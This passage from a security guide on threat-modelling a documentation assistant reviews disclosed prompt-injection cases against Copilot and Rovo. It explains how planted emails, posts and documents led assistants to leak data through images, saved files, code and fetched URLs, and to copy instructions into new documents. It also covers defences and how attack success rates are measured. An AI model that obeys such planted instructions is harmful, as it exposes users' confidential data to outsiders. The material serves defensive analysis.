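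Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the public disclosure, and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it. The paper adds that Copilot now strips the overlooked notation from incoming outside content.

Reddy and Gujral also suggest putting outside text between special tags and telling the model never to obey anything inside them. They didn't test this, and Ye and colleagues' results on role tags give reason to doubt it would be enough. Their proposal to control access by a text's origin is stronger if ordinary code enforces it. An email from outside the company would then never appear in the same prompt as internal documents, but Copilot would be less useful to anyone who wants to compare the two.

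### SearchLeak

In June 2026 Varonis disclosed another leak, this time from the search function in the business version of Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the attacker sent an employee a link to Microsoft's own site with a prompt in the address, much as in RovoBlast. One click ran the prompt in the employee's session. Copilot could then search the employee's email, calendar, and any company files the employee had permission to open.

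The demonstrated attack stole only an email's subject line. That can still be serious, because some services put security codes there, and an attacker with an unexpired code may be able to get into another account.

The data again left through an image request. Copilot had a safeguard that wrapped its answers so that the browser would treat any code in them as plain text. But Copilot displays an answer while the model is still writing it, and the safeguard applied the wrapping only after the model had finished. The browser requested the image as soon as it appeared, which sent the data out before the wrapping was applied.

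The content security policy should still have blocked a request to the attacker's server. However, it allowed images from Bing, which has a search-by-picture feature. When a user enters a picture's address, Bing's server fetches the picture. The attack used this feature to send the stolen title to the attacker's server.

Microsoft patched the flaw. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that raters disagreed about its severity. Taler advises other developers to clean an answer when the page displays it. If the example assistant shows its answers word by word, the code could hold back each link until the model has finished writing it, check the address, and then send it to the browser. The page could more simply ignore Markdown images, and most answers about software would lose little.

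### ReLeak

Aim Labs, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, returned to Copilot, and on 3 December 2026 Simonovich (2026) disclosed three more zero-click chains in *ReLeak*. Each chain began, as in EchoLeak, with an email that the employee didn't have to open. When the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, it retrieved the email, followed the hidden instructions and collected confidential material that the employee was entitled to see. The chains differed in how they got the data out.

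| Chain | Exit | What contacted the attacker's server | Date of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | An image in the answer | Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| File | A link in a document that Copilot saved | Microsoft's background processing of files | 11 November 2026 |
| Code | A program that Copilot wrote and ran | The program itself | 17 September 2026 |

The image chain resembles SearchLeak without the click. The other two used abilities that turn Copilot into more than a chat window.

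In the file chain, Copilot created a document with a link whose address contained the stolen data, and saved it to the company's online storage. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* (Tamilselvan, 2026) reports that a request reached the researchers' server between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, though nobody had opened the document. The attack worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The researchers thought an automatic link inspector had sent the requests, based on their timing and technical details. A content security policy could not have stopped them because no browser was involved. An employee watching the screen would have seen only the assistant saving a file.

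The code chain used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs for tasks such as calculations. Microsoft states in its documentation that these programs run on isolated machines with no traffic in or out, but the researchers' program sent confidential data directly to an outside server. Tamilselvan distinguishes between settings that tell a program how to connect and a block in the network itself. A program can ignore the settings, so only the block protects the data if an attacker controls the program.

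All three chains also got past Microsoft's protection against planted instructions. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

### Why the leaks returned

Microsoft's fixes closed particular routes for leaking data, and the researchers found others. The list of allowed image sites that Ravia published in 2025 had almost 30 entries, including Bing, and 11 of them covered every address under a domain. A year later, SearchLeak used Bing to send data out. So did ReLeak, which Cato reported to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, after the SearchLeak patch. A team that had checked whether each listed site would fetch an address supplied by a stranger might have found the problem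 in 2025.

New functions also created new ways for data to leave. A policy for images has no effect on a saved spreadsheet, so a company that removes every image from its answers may still be exposed if one of its programs opens links in files. ReLeak is a reason to redraw the data-flow diagram whenever the assistant gains an ability.

Other products have had flaws like Copilot's. When EchoLeak became public, Willison wrote that he had already seen similar attacks "in a dozen different products", all with the lethal trifecta. PromptArmor has published examples of data leaking through rendered images in an email assistant, Hugging Face's chat service and OpenAI's API logs, among others.

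These accounts come mostly from companies that sell AI security, and they describe successful attempts without showing how many failed or how much skilled labour each success took. The labour needed is probably falling, though. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that AI agents helped Cato's researchers by preparing tests, studying Copilot's refusals and adjusting the next attempt.

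Closing exits is easier for the example company than for Microsoft, which has to let Copilot display pictures from dozens of its own services, some of which handle addresses in complicated ways. The example company needs pictures only from its manual. It can keep them on a server that stores files and fetches nothing, and allow the browser to load images only from there. The attack that worked against Microsoft's list would then have no allowed site to use, provided nobody later adds one for convenience.

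Researchers have not reported harm from most of these flaws. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Cato knew of no victims or real attacks when it disclosed ReLeak. Taler doesn't say whether criminals had used SearchLeak. Victims would have had little to notice, since EchoLeak could suppress any mention of the email and a broken picture looks like an ordinary fault. Microsoft was better placed to detect attacks, because its own servers made the final request in most of these chains, so its statement about EchoLeak is some reassurance. But that statement covers one flaw in one product, and a smaller company may not keep the records it would need to rule out harm to its own customers.

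### When the answer does the harm

An attacker can sometimes steal data without a way to send it out of the conversation automatically. A planted post could make the example assistant tell a customer that their session has expired and that they should sign in again at an address the attacker controls. The customer may then enter their password there.

In a case at the online bank bunq, the assistant's answer itself contained a convincing phishing message. Such a message doesn't have to get past spam filters or imitate the company's style, as a phishing email does, because it appears on the company's own site in reply to a question the customer asked. Even a careful customer who ignores strange emails has no particular reason to distrust it.

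A list of allowed image sites does nothing against this, but a filter on links helps. The example assistant could make only links to the company's own site clickable and either show other addresses as plain text or leave them out. Customers would lose direct links to other firms' documentation, which matters for a product that connects to many others. The company could allow links to a short list of those firms, but it should leave out sites where anyone can publish a page. It should be just as careful with its own forum, because a post that the assistant links to could itself link to a phishing site.

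Even a perfect link filter doesn't remove harmful advice planted in the answer's text, such as a telephone number to call or an instruction to paste a password into a support ticket. The company can lower the risk by having ordinary code add a fixed notice beside the answer, saying that the assistant never asks for passwords, but customers soon stop noticing a message that appears every time. Planted advice belongs with false answers in the threat model, because the model is repeating text from its prompt and the harm depends on who believes it.

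### An assistant that opened the attacker's address

A fooled assistant can leak data through tool calls even if the page shows only plain text. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a leak in Rovo that is separate from RovoBlast and needs no malicious link.

In the demonstration, an employee uploaded a ticket-organising guide that contained hidden instructions, then asked Rovo to put the company's tickets in order. Rovo searched the tickets and the company's documents. Following the hidden instructions, it added what it had found to a URL on the attacker's server and opened that URL with its web-reading tool. The tickets and documents then appeared in the attacker's log. Rovo never asked for approval, and if the employee later returned to the conversation, it showed sensible suggestions about the tickets and no trace of the leak.

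The instructions came from an uploaded file, but PromptArmor says they could also have come from a support ticket or a connected service, which is close to the example assistant's situation.

Atlassian offers a setting that switches off web search for a whole organisation. The attack still worked with web search switched off, because the setting didn't remove the tool that opens search results. An administrator could have wrongly believed that Rovo couldn't reach the outside web. A company that relies on such a setting should test it by asking the assistant to open an address on a server the company controls and checking whether the server receives a request.

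PromptArmor reported the problem in May 2026 and published it more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable. PromptArmor blames the lack of restrictions on addresses that the model constructs itself. The obvious restriction for the example assistant is to let the fetching tool open only addresses that the user has typed or pasted. Ordinary code can enforce this by refusing any address that doesn't appear, character for character, in the user's message.

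A looser rule would let the tool open any address that appears somewhere in the prompt, on the grounds that the model can't have added stolen data to it. But the choice between addresses also carries information. If a planted post contains *N* addresses on the attacker's server, each request tells the attacker which one the model chose, and so conveys up to

log₂ *N* bits

If an attacker supplies 64 addresses, the assistant's choice of which one to open can reveal six bits, enough to identify one character from an alphabet of 64. Twelve requests could reveal a twelve-character password. Current models might make mistakes in this task, and a limit on tool calls would slow the leak, but a strict rule that the tool opens only addresses the user pasted removes the problem. Addresses in retrieved documents don't count as the user's own, and the tool should open each pasted address only once.

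If a customer pastes a link to an error report that continues on a second page, the strict rule prevents the assistant from following the link to that page. The assistant can ask the customer for the second address, which is a small nuisance compared with losing a ticket.

### Documents that pass instructions on

A planted instruction normally has to be in the prompt to do anything. If the assistant can write documents that it or another assistant will later read, it can copy the instruction into them, where it can remain even after the original source is deleted.

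Håkon Måløy's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) demonstrates how hidden instructions can spread between documents through Copilot in Microsoft Word. Suppose an employee downloads a market analysis with hidden instructions and gives it to Copilot as source material for a financial report. Copilot alters some of the company's own figures in the report and copies the hidden instructions into it. The employee shares the report, and the same thing happens again when a colleague who has never seen the market analysis uses the report as material for another document, so deleting the original file would not stop the spread.

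Måløy mentions an earlier experiment, Morris II, in which instructions copied themselves through AI email assistants. The Word study is notable for using a common office program and everyday work tasks.

Microsoft's attempts to fix the problem did not stop the attack. Måløy reported it on 6 March 2026, and a new editing function in April blocked the original wording. The day he confirmed this, he found a new version that worked by manipulating financial figures. On 14 July Microsoft moved the function to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day he reproduced the whole attack, including the copying, with the even newer GPT-5.6. When he published on 28 July, after 144 days of coordination, he knew of no robust defence against attacks of this kind, so he described the danger without releasing the attack text.

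The study doesn't report how often the attack works, so we can't tell whether an infected document would spread through a company or die out after a copy or two. The sequence of repairs still supports David C's warning about filters that attackers can evade by rewording. It also suggests caution about relying on the next model to stop the attack, at least for an assistant whose job is to rewrite the material it is given.

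The example assistant writes no reports, but it opens tickets, and the company indexes them. A planted instruction could make the model open a ticket that contains the same instruction, for another conversation to retrieve. Suppose that *m* later conversations retrieve each such ticket, and that in each of them the model obeys and makes a working copy with probability *p*. Each ticket then leads to

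*m* × *p*

new ones on average. If *p* is 3% and 20 conversations retrieve each ticket, the figure is 0.6, and the spread dies out after an average total of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 tickets, including the first. If 50 conversations retrieve each ticket, the figure is 1.5. The tenth generation would contain about 58 tickets, and the numbers would go on growing until the copies began to crowd one another out of the few passages that the retriever returns.

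These numbers are invented, and *p* is probably lower than the rate at which a model obeys a simple command, because the copy has to be good enough to work. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows what the company can change. A permission filter reduces *m* by limiting who can retrieve the ticket. Keeping the assistant's own tickets out of the index until a staff member has rewritten them reduces *m* to zero, and is much easier than trying to make *p* small enough.

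The same danger exists wherever an assistant stores text to read later. According to TechRadar, the CoSnitch attack also planted material in Copilot's persistent memory. The example assistant keeps no memory between conversations, and this danger is a reason to consider who could write to such a memory before adding one.

### What each kind of tool adds

A team deciding which tools to keep can compare them by what a planted instruction could do with each one.

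| Kind of tool | In the example assistant | Harm it adds | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching the tickets and wiki | Brings more private text, and perhaps more planted text, into the prompt | There is nothing to undo until the text leaves or changes an answer |
| Writing | Opening a ticket | False records, wasted staff time, and instructions that reach later conversations | Usually, if a log shows which tickets the assistant wrote |
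| Sending | Fetching a web address | Private text reaches an outsider | No |
| Running code | None | Depends on what the program can reach, and may include all of the above | Depends on what the program did |

Tools that only read data change nothing, but they add risk because they determine how much an attacker can steal. A single planted instruction can expose far more data if the assistant can search every ticket than if it can see only the ticket under discussion. A tool that sends data leaks very little when the prompt contains nothing private, which is part of the reasoning behind the Rule of Two.

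It can be hard to tell which row a tool belongs in. The fetching tool belongs under sending, even though it sounds like a reading tool. In ReLeak, saving a document became a sending action when another Microsoft program opened the link inside it. The example company's ticket tool would become a sending tool if the ticket system emailed a copy to an address the model could fill in. The team should classify each tool by everything that happens after the call, including what other systems do automatically.

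Tools that run code need the most care. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a malicious document that gave an attacker a live connection to someone else's Copilot conversation. The attacker could send a prompt, read the reply and decide what to ask next. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* reports a similar result from a malicious add-on, which read commands from the attacker's server and sent back mail, files and chats. A two-way connection lets attackers look around before choosing what to steal, which the EchoLeak attacker had to decide in advance. A documentation assistant can explain code without running it, so the example company has little reason to take this risk.

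### Asking the user first

To guard against these dangers, many products ask the user to approve an action before the assistant takes it. Rovo did not ask for approval before the leak, and a well-designed request might have stopped it. An employee who had asked for tidier tickets would have a fair chance of noticing something wrong when asked to approve sending the tickets' text to an unknown website.

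An approval request is useful only if it shows accurately what the tool call will do. If the model writes the description, a planted instruction can make the model write a reassuring one, such as "Look up best practices for ticket management". Ordinary code should instead build the request from the actual tool call and show the destination and all the text that would be sent. Even then, stolen text in a URL may look like the meaningless strings of letters in many legitimate URLs.

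Confirmation prompts can't cover every way data can leave either. An image loads as soon as it appears, and no one would use an assistant that asked permission for each one. In the ReLeak file chain, the employee might well have approved saving a document, because that is a normal thing to do. The dangerous step came minutes later, in a system where no user was present to confirm it.

Måløy's advice to Word users also relies on people. He recommends checking every attached document before using it with Copilot and checking the result before sharing it. These checks are sensible while there is no fix, but the instructions are hidden, and a reader who doesn't already know the correct figures may not spot an altered one. Reading every source closely also takes up much of the time users hoped to save with Copilot.

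People also tend to approve whatever they are shown, as most of the developers in Anthropic's test did. Sometimes the person asked to approve is the wrong one. An anonymous visitor who wants to plant text in the index will readily approve opening a ticket. A customer may approve a ticket without being able to tell that its instructions will later mislead a support agent.

Confirmation is most useful for an action that is rare, easy to understand and harmful mainly to the person who approves it. Opening a ticket meets the first two conditions when the customer is innocent. The assistant should show the complete ticket as plain text, so that nothing is hidden, and let the customer edit it before sending. Reviewing the ticket would also catch honest mistakes, which are probably more common than attacks.

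The example company doesn't need a button for fetching, because a user who pastes an address has already shown which page the assistant should open. The strict rule permits one request to exactly that address, and a planted instruction can't widen that permission.

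## Whether impact times ease of attack gives a sound ranking

Some safeguards, such as blocking outside images, have so few drawbacks that the example company can add them without ranking threats first. Others take weeks of work or remove something customers like, such as answers drawn from the forum, so the company has to decide which threats justify them. The usual way to decide is to multiply each threat's impact by its ease of attack.

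### Two scales from 1 to 5

The example company already has its impact scale, which runs from 1 for embarrassment to 5 for a leak of most customers' confidential information or a threat to the company's survival. Ease of attack needs more work to define because it has four parts. The company could score them like this:

| Score | Access | Skill | Money | Attempts for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
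| 5 | The public website or an ordinary customer account | Writing plain sentences | Under $10 | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | A victim who clicks a link or copies text in | Following published instructions | $10 to $100 | 3 to 10 |
| 3 | An ordinary employee's account | Adapting a published attack | $100 to $1,000 | 11 to 100 |
| 2 | A staff account with special rights | Weeks of work by a specialist | $1,000 to $10,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
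| 1 | An administrator's or supplier's access | Original research by a skilled team | Over $10,000 | Over 1,000 |

The team can choose the exact limits but should write them down before scoring. Each cell already specifies its adversary, so the access column measures how many people are in that position. Anyone can be an anonymous visitor, but only a few people administer the index. An attempt is an action the attacker has to take, such as sending a question or publishing a post.

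The ease of the whole attack is the lowest of the four scores, because an attacker has to meet every requirement. For example, an administrator can rewrite a passage in the index on the first attempt, without spending money or needing special skill. The average of 1, 5, 5 and 5 is 4, which would make the attack look easy even though very few people could carry it out.

Taking the lowest score can also mislead. Ward and Harguess (2025) point out in *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* that insiders skip the early stages of an attack, such as studying the target and preparing tools, and can start poisoning documents straight away. If the company has just dismissed an administrator on bad terms, it should look at all four scores.

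An attack can quickly become easier while its impact stays the same. Anyone could have sent the email in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, so its access score would have been 5. But the researchers had to find ways past four safeguards, which suggests a skill score of 1. Once someone publishes such a method, anyone who can follow instructions can use it until the vendor fixes the flaw, so the skill score rises to 4.

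### From one attempt to a campaign

Experiments often report how often a single attempt succeeds, but an attacker may need only one success in a long campaign. By the formula for *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, an attack that works only 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty. To fill in the last column of the table, the team needs the number of attempts that gives an even chance:

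*n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.69 / *p*

For *p* = 2% the answer is about 35 attempts, which scores 3.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some targets are much easier than others, and the average doesn't show this. Suppose an attacker tries fifty times to corrupt the answer to one question. The average success rate per attempt, across all the questions the attacker might have picked, is 2%.

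| How the 2% average arises | Chance of success within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every question has a 2% chance | 64% |
| Half of the questions have a 4% chance and half have none | 44% |
| One question in 50 always works and the others never do | 2% |

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) saw the effect of uneven odds in two older Llama models. They sent each model 100 harmful requests under 49 settings, some of which made its answers vary more than others, and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. But the chance that at least one of the 49 answers was harmful rose as the answers became more varied, because more requests had a small chance of getting a harmful answer instead of almost none.

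Attempts can also affect one another. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts, and one who gets caught will do worse. Suppose that after each failed attempt, the company notices and blocks the attacker with probability *d*. An attacker who never gives up then succeeds with probability

*p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 2% and *d* = 10%, the attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding before being blocked. If the company notices only 1% of failures, the chance is 67%. The company can therefore make an attack harder by watching for failures, even if the model is no harder to fool. This works only if the block holds, and a block barely slows an attacker who can open a new forum account in a minute.

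A planted forum post is hard to score because each reader's question gives it another chance to work. Suppose a planted instruction works 3% of the time. If the model's response to each reader is independent, a single post has an even chance of working after about 23 questions, so the attacker needs only one attempt and the attack scores 5. If a given wording works either for everyone or for nobody, the attacker may have to write about 23 differently worded posts, which scores 3. The company's own test of planted posts can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

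### Why success rates from different tests don't compare

Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared two methods of getting a Llama 2 model to comply with harmful requests. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for the rival. But for its own method, it generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, while for the rival it generated only one. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 was harmful, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

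Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well repetition works on its own. They sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model up to 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers vary widely, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. In another study, which judged success differently, the best of 17 elaborate methods scored 88%.

The judge is a further source of error, since most experiments use a program to decide whether an attack succeeded. Let *α* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will then be, on average,

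*t* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*)

In one of the paper's examples, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two sets of answers. The problem is worse when attacks rarely succeed. If the true rate is 1%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 2.9% and about two thirds of the counted successes are false. The example company should have a person read every answer that its own test counts as a success.

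These differences also affect the figures for current models. OpenAI reported that about 3% of indirect injections worked on GPT-6 Sol, while 0.3% of attempts worked on GPT-6.1 Terra in Gray Swan's public contest. These figures don't show that Terra is ten times as resistant, because the attackers, the tasks and the definition of success were different.

Defences are even harder to judge from published figures, because many developers test them only against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences using methods that adapt to the defence. The automated methods propose attacks, score the results, and use the best ones to produce the next batch. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had originally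 reported attack success rates near zero.

One of the 12 defences, Spotlighting, marks parts of the prompt with delimiters so that the model can tell which text to trust. Another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

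Even adaptive tests can give different results. In Ma and colleagues' test, rewritten attacks got past the filter PIGuard 28% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' attacks got past it 71% of the time, but their program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a customer posting on a forum would not. The two tests also used different assistants.

Nasr and colleagues gave themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken. They say they were not studying how hard it was, so their results are a poor guide to the money column, though they do help with skill. A filter that stops copied attacks but not adapted ones reduces the skill score from 4 to 3, and the team shouldn't lower the score further without running its own adaptive test.

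### The case for and against multiplying

If a company knew the probability of each attack in the coming year and the loss it would cause, it could multiply the two to get the expected loss, which is a reasonable basis for a budget. Scores from 1 to 5 are a rough substitute when those figures aren't available. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises the method but acknowledges that it is simple and intuitive, and that people favour it when they have little or no data.

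A single number also lets a team compare a leak with an outage, and the team has to make a decision to produce it. Two engineers who disagree about a score of 12 can see whether they disagree about the harm or the difficulty. The team can score a cell again after adding a safeguard to see how much has changed. Ward and Harguess do this for a RAG system that searches a company's documents, multiplying likelihood by impact before and after safeguards.

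The first problem with multiplying the scores is that they put attacks in order but don't measure how far apart the attacks are. Wolters Kluwer criticises British aviation guidance for using a table of multiplied scores, which implies that one combination of likelihood and severity is exactly twice as risky as another.

Multiplying the two scores can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Suppose impact 1 means a loss of $1,000 and each higher level means a loss ten times larger, up to $10 million for impact 5. Suppose too that an attack with ease 5 is certain to happen within a year, and that each lower level is a tenth as likely as the one above it.

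| Impact | Ease | Product | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | $10,000,000 × 0.01% = $1,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | $100,000 × 0.1% = $100 |

The second attack gets the higher score, although its expected loss is ten times smaller. On these scales, adding impact and ease would give the right order. Most teams never decide how big the steps between their levels are, so they can't know whether to add or multiply.

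The best-known critique of such tables is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which examines grids that turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. Cox shows that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Such a grid can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and sometimes rates the smaller risk higher.

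Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why no choice of categories can prevent a risk matrix from ranking some risks in the wrong order. If risk is probability times impact, combinations with the same risk lie on a curve. The borders of the grid are straight lines, so the curve runs through several boxes, and some risks in a higher-rated box are smaller than some in a lower-rated one.

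The errors are worst when the most harmful events are also the least likely. In a grid of four boxes, with probability and impact each running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5, a risk is "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. Suppose the two values always add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.6 and impact 0.15 is medium, and its product is 0.09. One with probability 0.4 and impact 0.35 is low, but its product is 0.14. Every low risk has a higher product than every medium one, so the grid ranks the two groups in reverse order. Cox calls such a grid "worse than useless" because a random order would do better.

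In a documentation assistant, the more harmful attacks may well be harder to carry out. Any visitor can waste a little of the company's money, while an attack that exposes every customer's tickets may need an administrator's password. The pattern probably won't be as perfect as in the example, and some dangerous attacks are easy, such as posting a false answer on a forum.

Cox also worked out the requirements a grid must meet to avoid the worst contradictions. No risk in the lowest category can be greater than one in the highest, ratings must pass through an intermediate category between the lowest and the highest, and the grid must treat equal risks alike at both extremes. These modest requirements force the whole bottom row and left-hand column into the lowest category. An attack with impact 5 and ease 1 would then share a category with harmless attacks. That may be correct for expected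 losses, but few managers would accept it for an attack that could close the company.

Ties raise the same issue. Impact 5 times ease 2 equals 10, and so does impact 2 times ease 5. The first might be a dishonest support agent who copies most customers' tickets, and the second a visitor who annoys a few customers. The company can recover from the second however often it happens but may not recover from the first, so it shouldn't treat them as equal. Ties are common because the 25 combinations of scores have only 14 different products. If the example company scored all 224 cells, an average of 16 would share each product.

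### Whether people give consistent scores

Two people who use the same scale to rate the same attack may give it different scores. Microsoft learned this from DREAD, which stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Its teams rated a threat from 1 to 10 on each of these and combined the ratings. Microsoft had dropped the scheme by 2008 because the ratings were inconsistent and led to arguments.

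Two engineers can understand an attack perfectly well and still disagree about its score. If a planted instruction works 3% of the time, one engineer might give it 1 for reproducibility because it usually fails, while another gives it 9 because the attacker can keep trying. For discoverability, the first might give it 3 because the weakness is obscure, while the second gives it 10 on the assumption that attackers find everything. These two disagreements change the total by 15 points out of 50.

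Written definitions help less than one might expect. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people interpret verbal descriptions of probability very differently even when given guidelines on what the words mean. It also reports an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, a writer on measurement, in which 75% of answers on five-point scales were 3 or 4. If that held for both of the example company's scales, and the two scores were independent, 56% of the cells would have a product of 9, 12 or 16.

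The method remains popular despite these problems. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a review that found 30 papers in the industry's literature recommending risk matrices as best practice and showing one in use. The review lists the tendency to choose middle scores among the known flaws of risk matrices.

Experts can disagree about how severe a flaw is even when they use the same detailed standard, as they did with SearchLeak, the one-click leak from Copilot. Microsoft and analysts at the US government's National Vulnerability Database both used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which asks fixed questions about a flaw and converts the answers into a number from 0 to 10. Microsoft scored SearchLeak 6.5 (medium), and the database's analysts scored it 7.5 (high). Expert Insights attributes the difference to the question of whether the attack required the user to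 do anything. Microsoft answered yes because the victim had to click the link, and the database's analysts answered no.

The two agreed on everything else. For this kind of flaw, CVSS adds one number for impact to another for how easy the flaw is to exploit, then rounds up to one decimal place:

- With user interaction: 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, which becomes 6.5.
- Without user interaction: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which becomes 7.5.

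Counting the click therefore changes the score by one point. Microsoft seems right to count it, since the attack could not start without it. The Next Web reported that the US database also gave 6.5, but the change history in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a page on the tracking site CVEfeed, shows that the separate rating was added on 8 June.

Taler, whose company found the flaw and may have had reason to exaggerate it, called it critical. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) also gives the severity as "Critical", alongside a CVSS score of 6.5. The "Critical" label comes from Microsoft's own rating system, which is separate from CVSS. Microsoft thus gave the same flaw two ratings that suggest different levels of urgency.

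CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, answers separate questions about a vulnerability without adding up the answers. Its assessment, listed on another tracking site's page also called *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, records no known exploitation, an attack that criminals can't easily automate, and a partial technical impact. A reader can disagree with one of these answers without working out how it affected a total.

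The example company should do something similar by writing a short reason beside each score. It can also have two people score every cell separately and discuss only those where they differ by two or more. In a comment on Eight to Late's post about Cox, someone who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme describes a further remedy, defining all five levels in specific engineering terms for each class of risk. For example, "an outsider can read another customer's ticket" leaves less room for argument than "serious".

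### Votes, incidents and the "defense effect"

A team could try to replace these judgements with counts of what has gone wrong elsewhere, as OWASP did in part for its 2026 list. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automatic classifiers to assign each to a type of risk.

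OWASP then gave the practitioners' vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP did this because the list is meant to express a consensus, and because a single unusual year of incidents could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of people. The incidents still had enough weight to move a risk up or down when they differed greatly from the vote.

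Prompt injection came first in the vote, but on incidents alone it would not have been in the top ten. It kept first place. A simple weighted average of ranks would not have produced that result. With a rank of 1 in the vote and at least 11 in the incident data, prompt injection would have averaged at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

That would put it behind sensitive information disclosure if both sources ranked that risk second, and Invicti says the vote and the data fully agreed on it. OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks, such as the size of each risk's lead in the vote, or used its judgement at the end. A team that copies the 75/25 split has to make the same choice, which can change the order.

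OWASP attributes the shortage of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". It argues, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, that teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and the count understates the risk. This is plausible, because a low count can result from defenses that are still needed.

But the argument could protect any favourite risk from contrary evidence. If many incidents prove that a risk is serious and few prove that the defences are working, no count could ever lower its rank. The explanation needs a test, and it helps to separate the things that determine the count:

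recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share that someone notices and reports

The defense effect would explain the low count by a low success rate, but the count could also be low because few capable attackers have tried or because victims don't notice. Khodayari and colleagues searched the web and found mostly crude injections, which supports the first alternative. The second is also likely, since an image request can leak data without showing anything unusual on the screen, whereas a customer who acts on a wrong answer will probably complain. This could partly explain why misinformation ranked so much higher in the incident data than in the vote.

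Classification could also matter. Microsoft's record for SearchLeak describes it as information disclosure through "command injection" and doesn't mention prompt injection. Someone classifying it from that description might count it as a leak rather than a prompt injection.

To test the defence effect, companies could publish the number of injection attempts their defences block, which would show whether many attackers are trying. They could also run the same attacks on a copy of an assistant with its defences on and off. If the success rate hardly changes, the defences can't explain the low count. Researchers could check whether assistants with weak defences have more incidents per million conversations than similar assistants with strong ones. To measure reporting, a company could stage successful attacks without warning its security staff and count how many the staff notice.

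Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defenses they tested, which is hard to reconcile with the defense effect. Both can be true if real attackers are much less persistent than researchers, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks. But then the low count depends partly on attackers' lack of effort and could rise quickly.

When scoring its own threats, the example company should use incidents mainly to find kinds of harm it has overlooked. Ease of attack describes what an attacker would need, so it doesn't fall just because nobody has tried the attack yet.

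### When to use each method

CVSS suits a specific flaw in a widely used product, because a common scale helps customers discuss the flaw and decide how quickly to install the fix. It is less suited to an unfinished design, partly because the base score doesn't reflect what a particular company stores, though users can adjust it. CVSS also rates an attack's complexity only as "low" or "high", which is a crude way to describe an instruction that works 3% of the time. Ward and Harguess prefer to catalogue general weaknesses, such as a failure to check a model's output, because the configuration of AI systems is hard to track.

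OWASP has an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), and Invicti reports that the 2026 list maps all ten of its risks to it. Early drafts of AIVSS started from a CVSS score and adjusted it for features such as autonomy, access to tools and memory. This should help a company that runs many agents decide which need attention first. The example company has one assistant with two tools, so those features would be the same for almost every cell and would do little to rank them. A score that starts from CVSS is also open to disputes like the one over SearchLeak's click.

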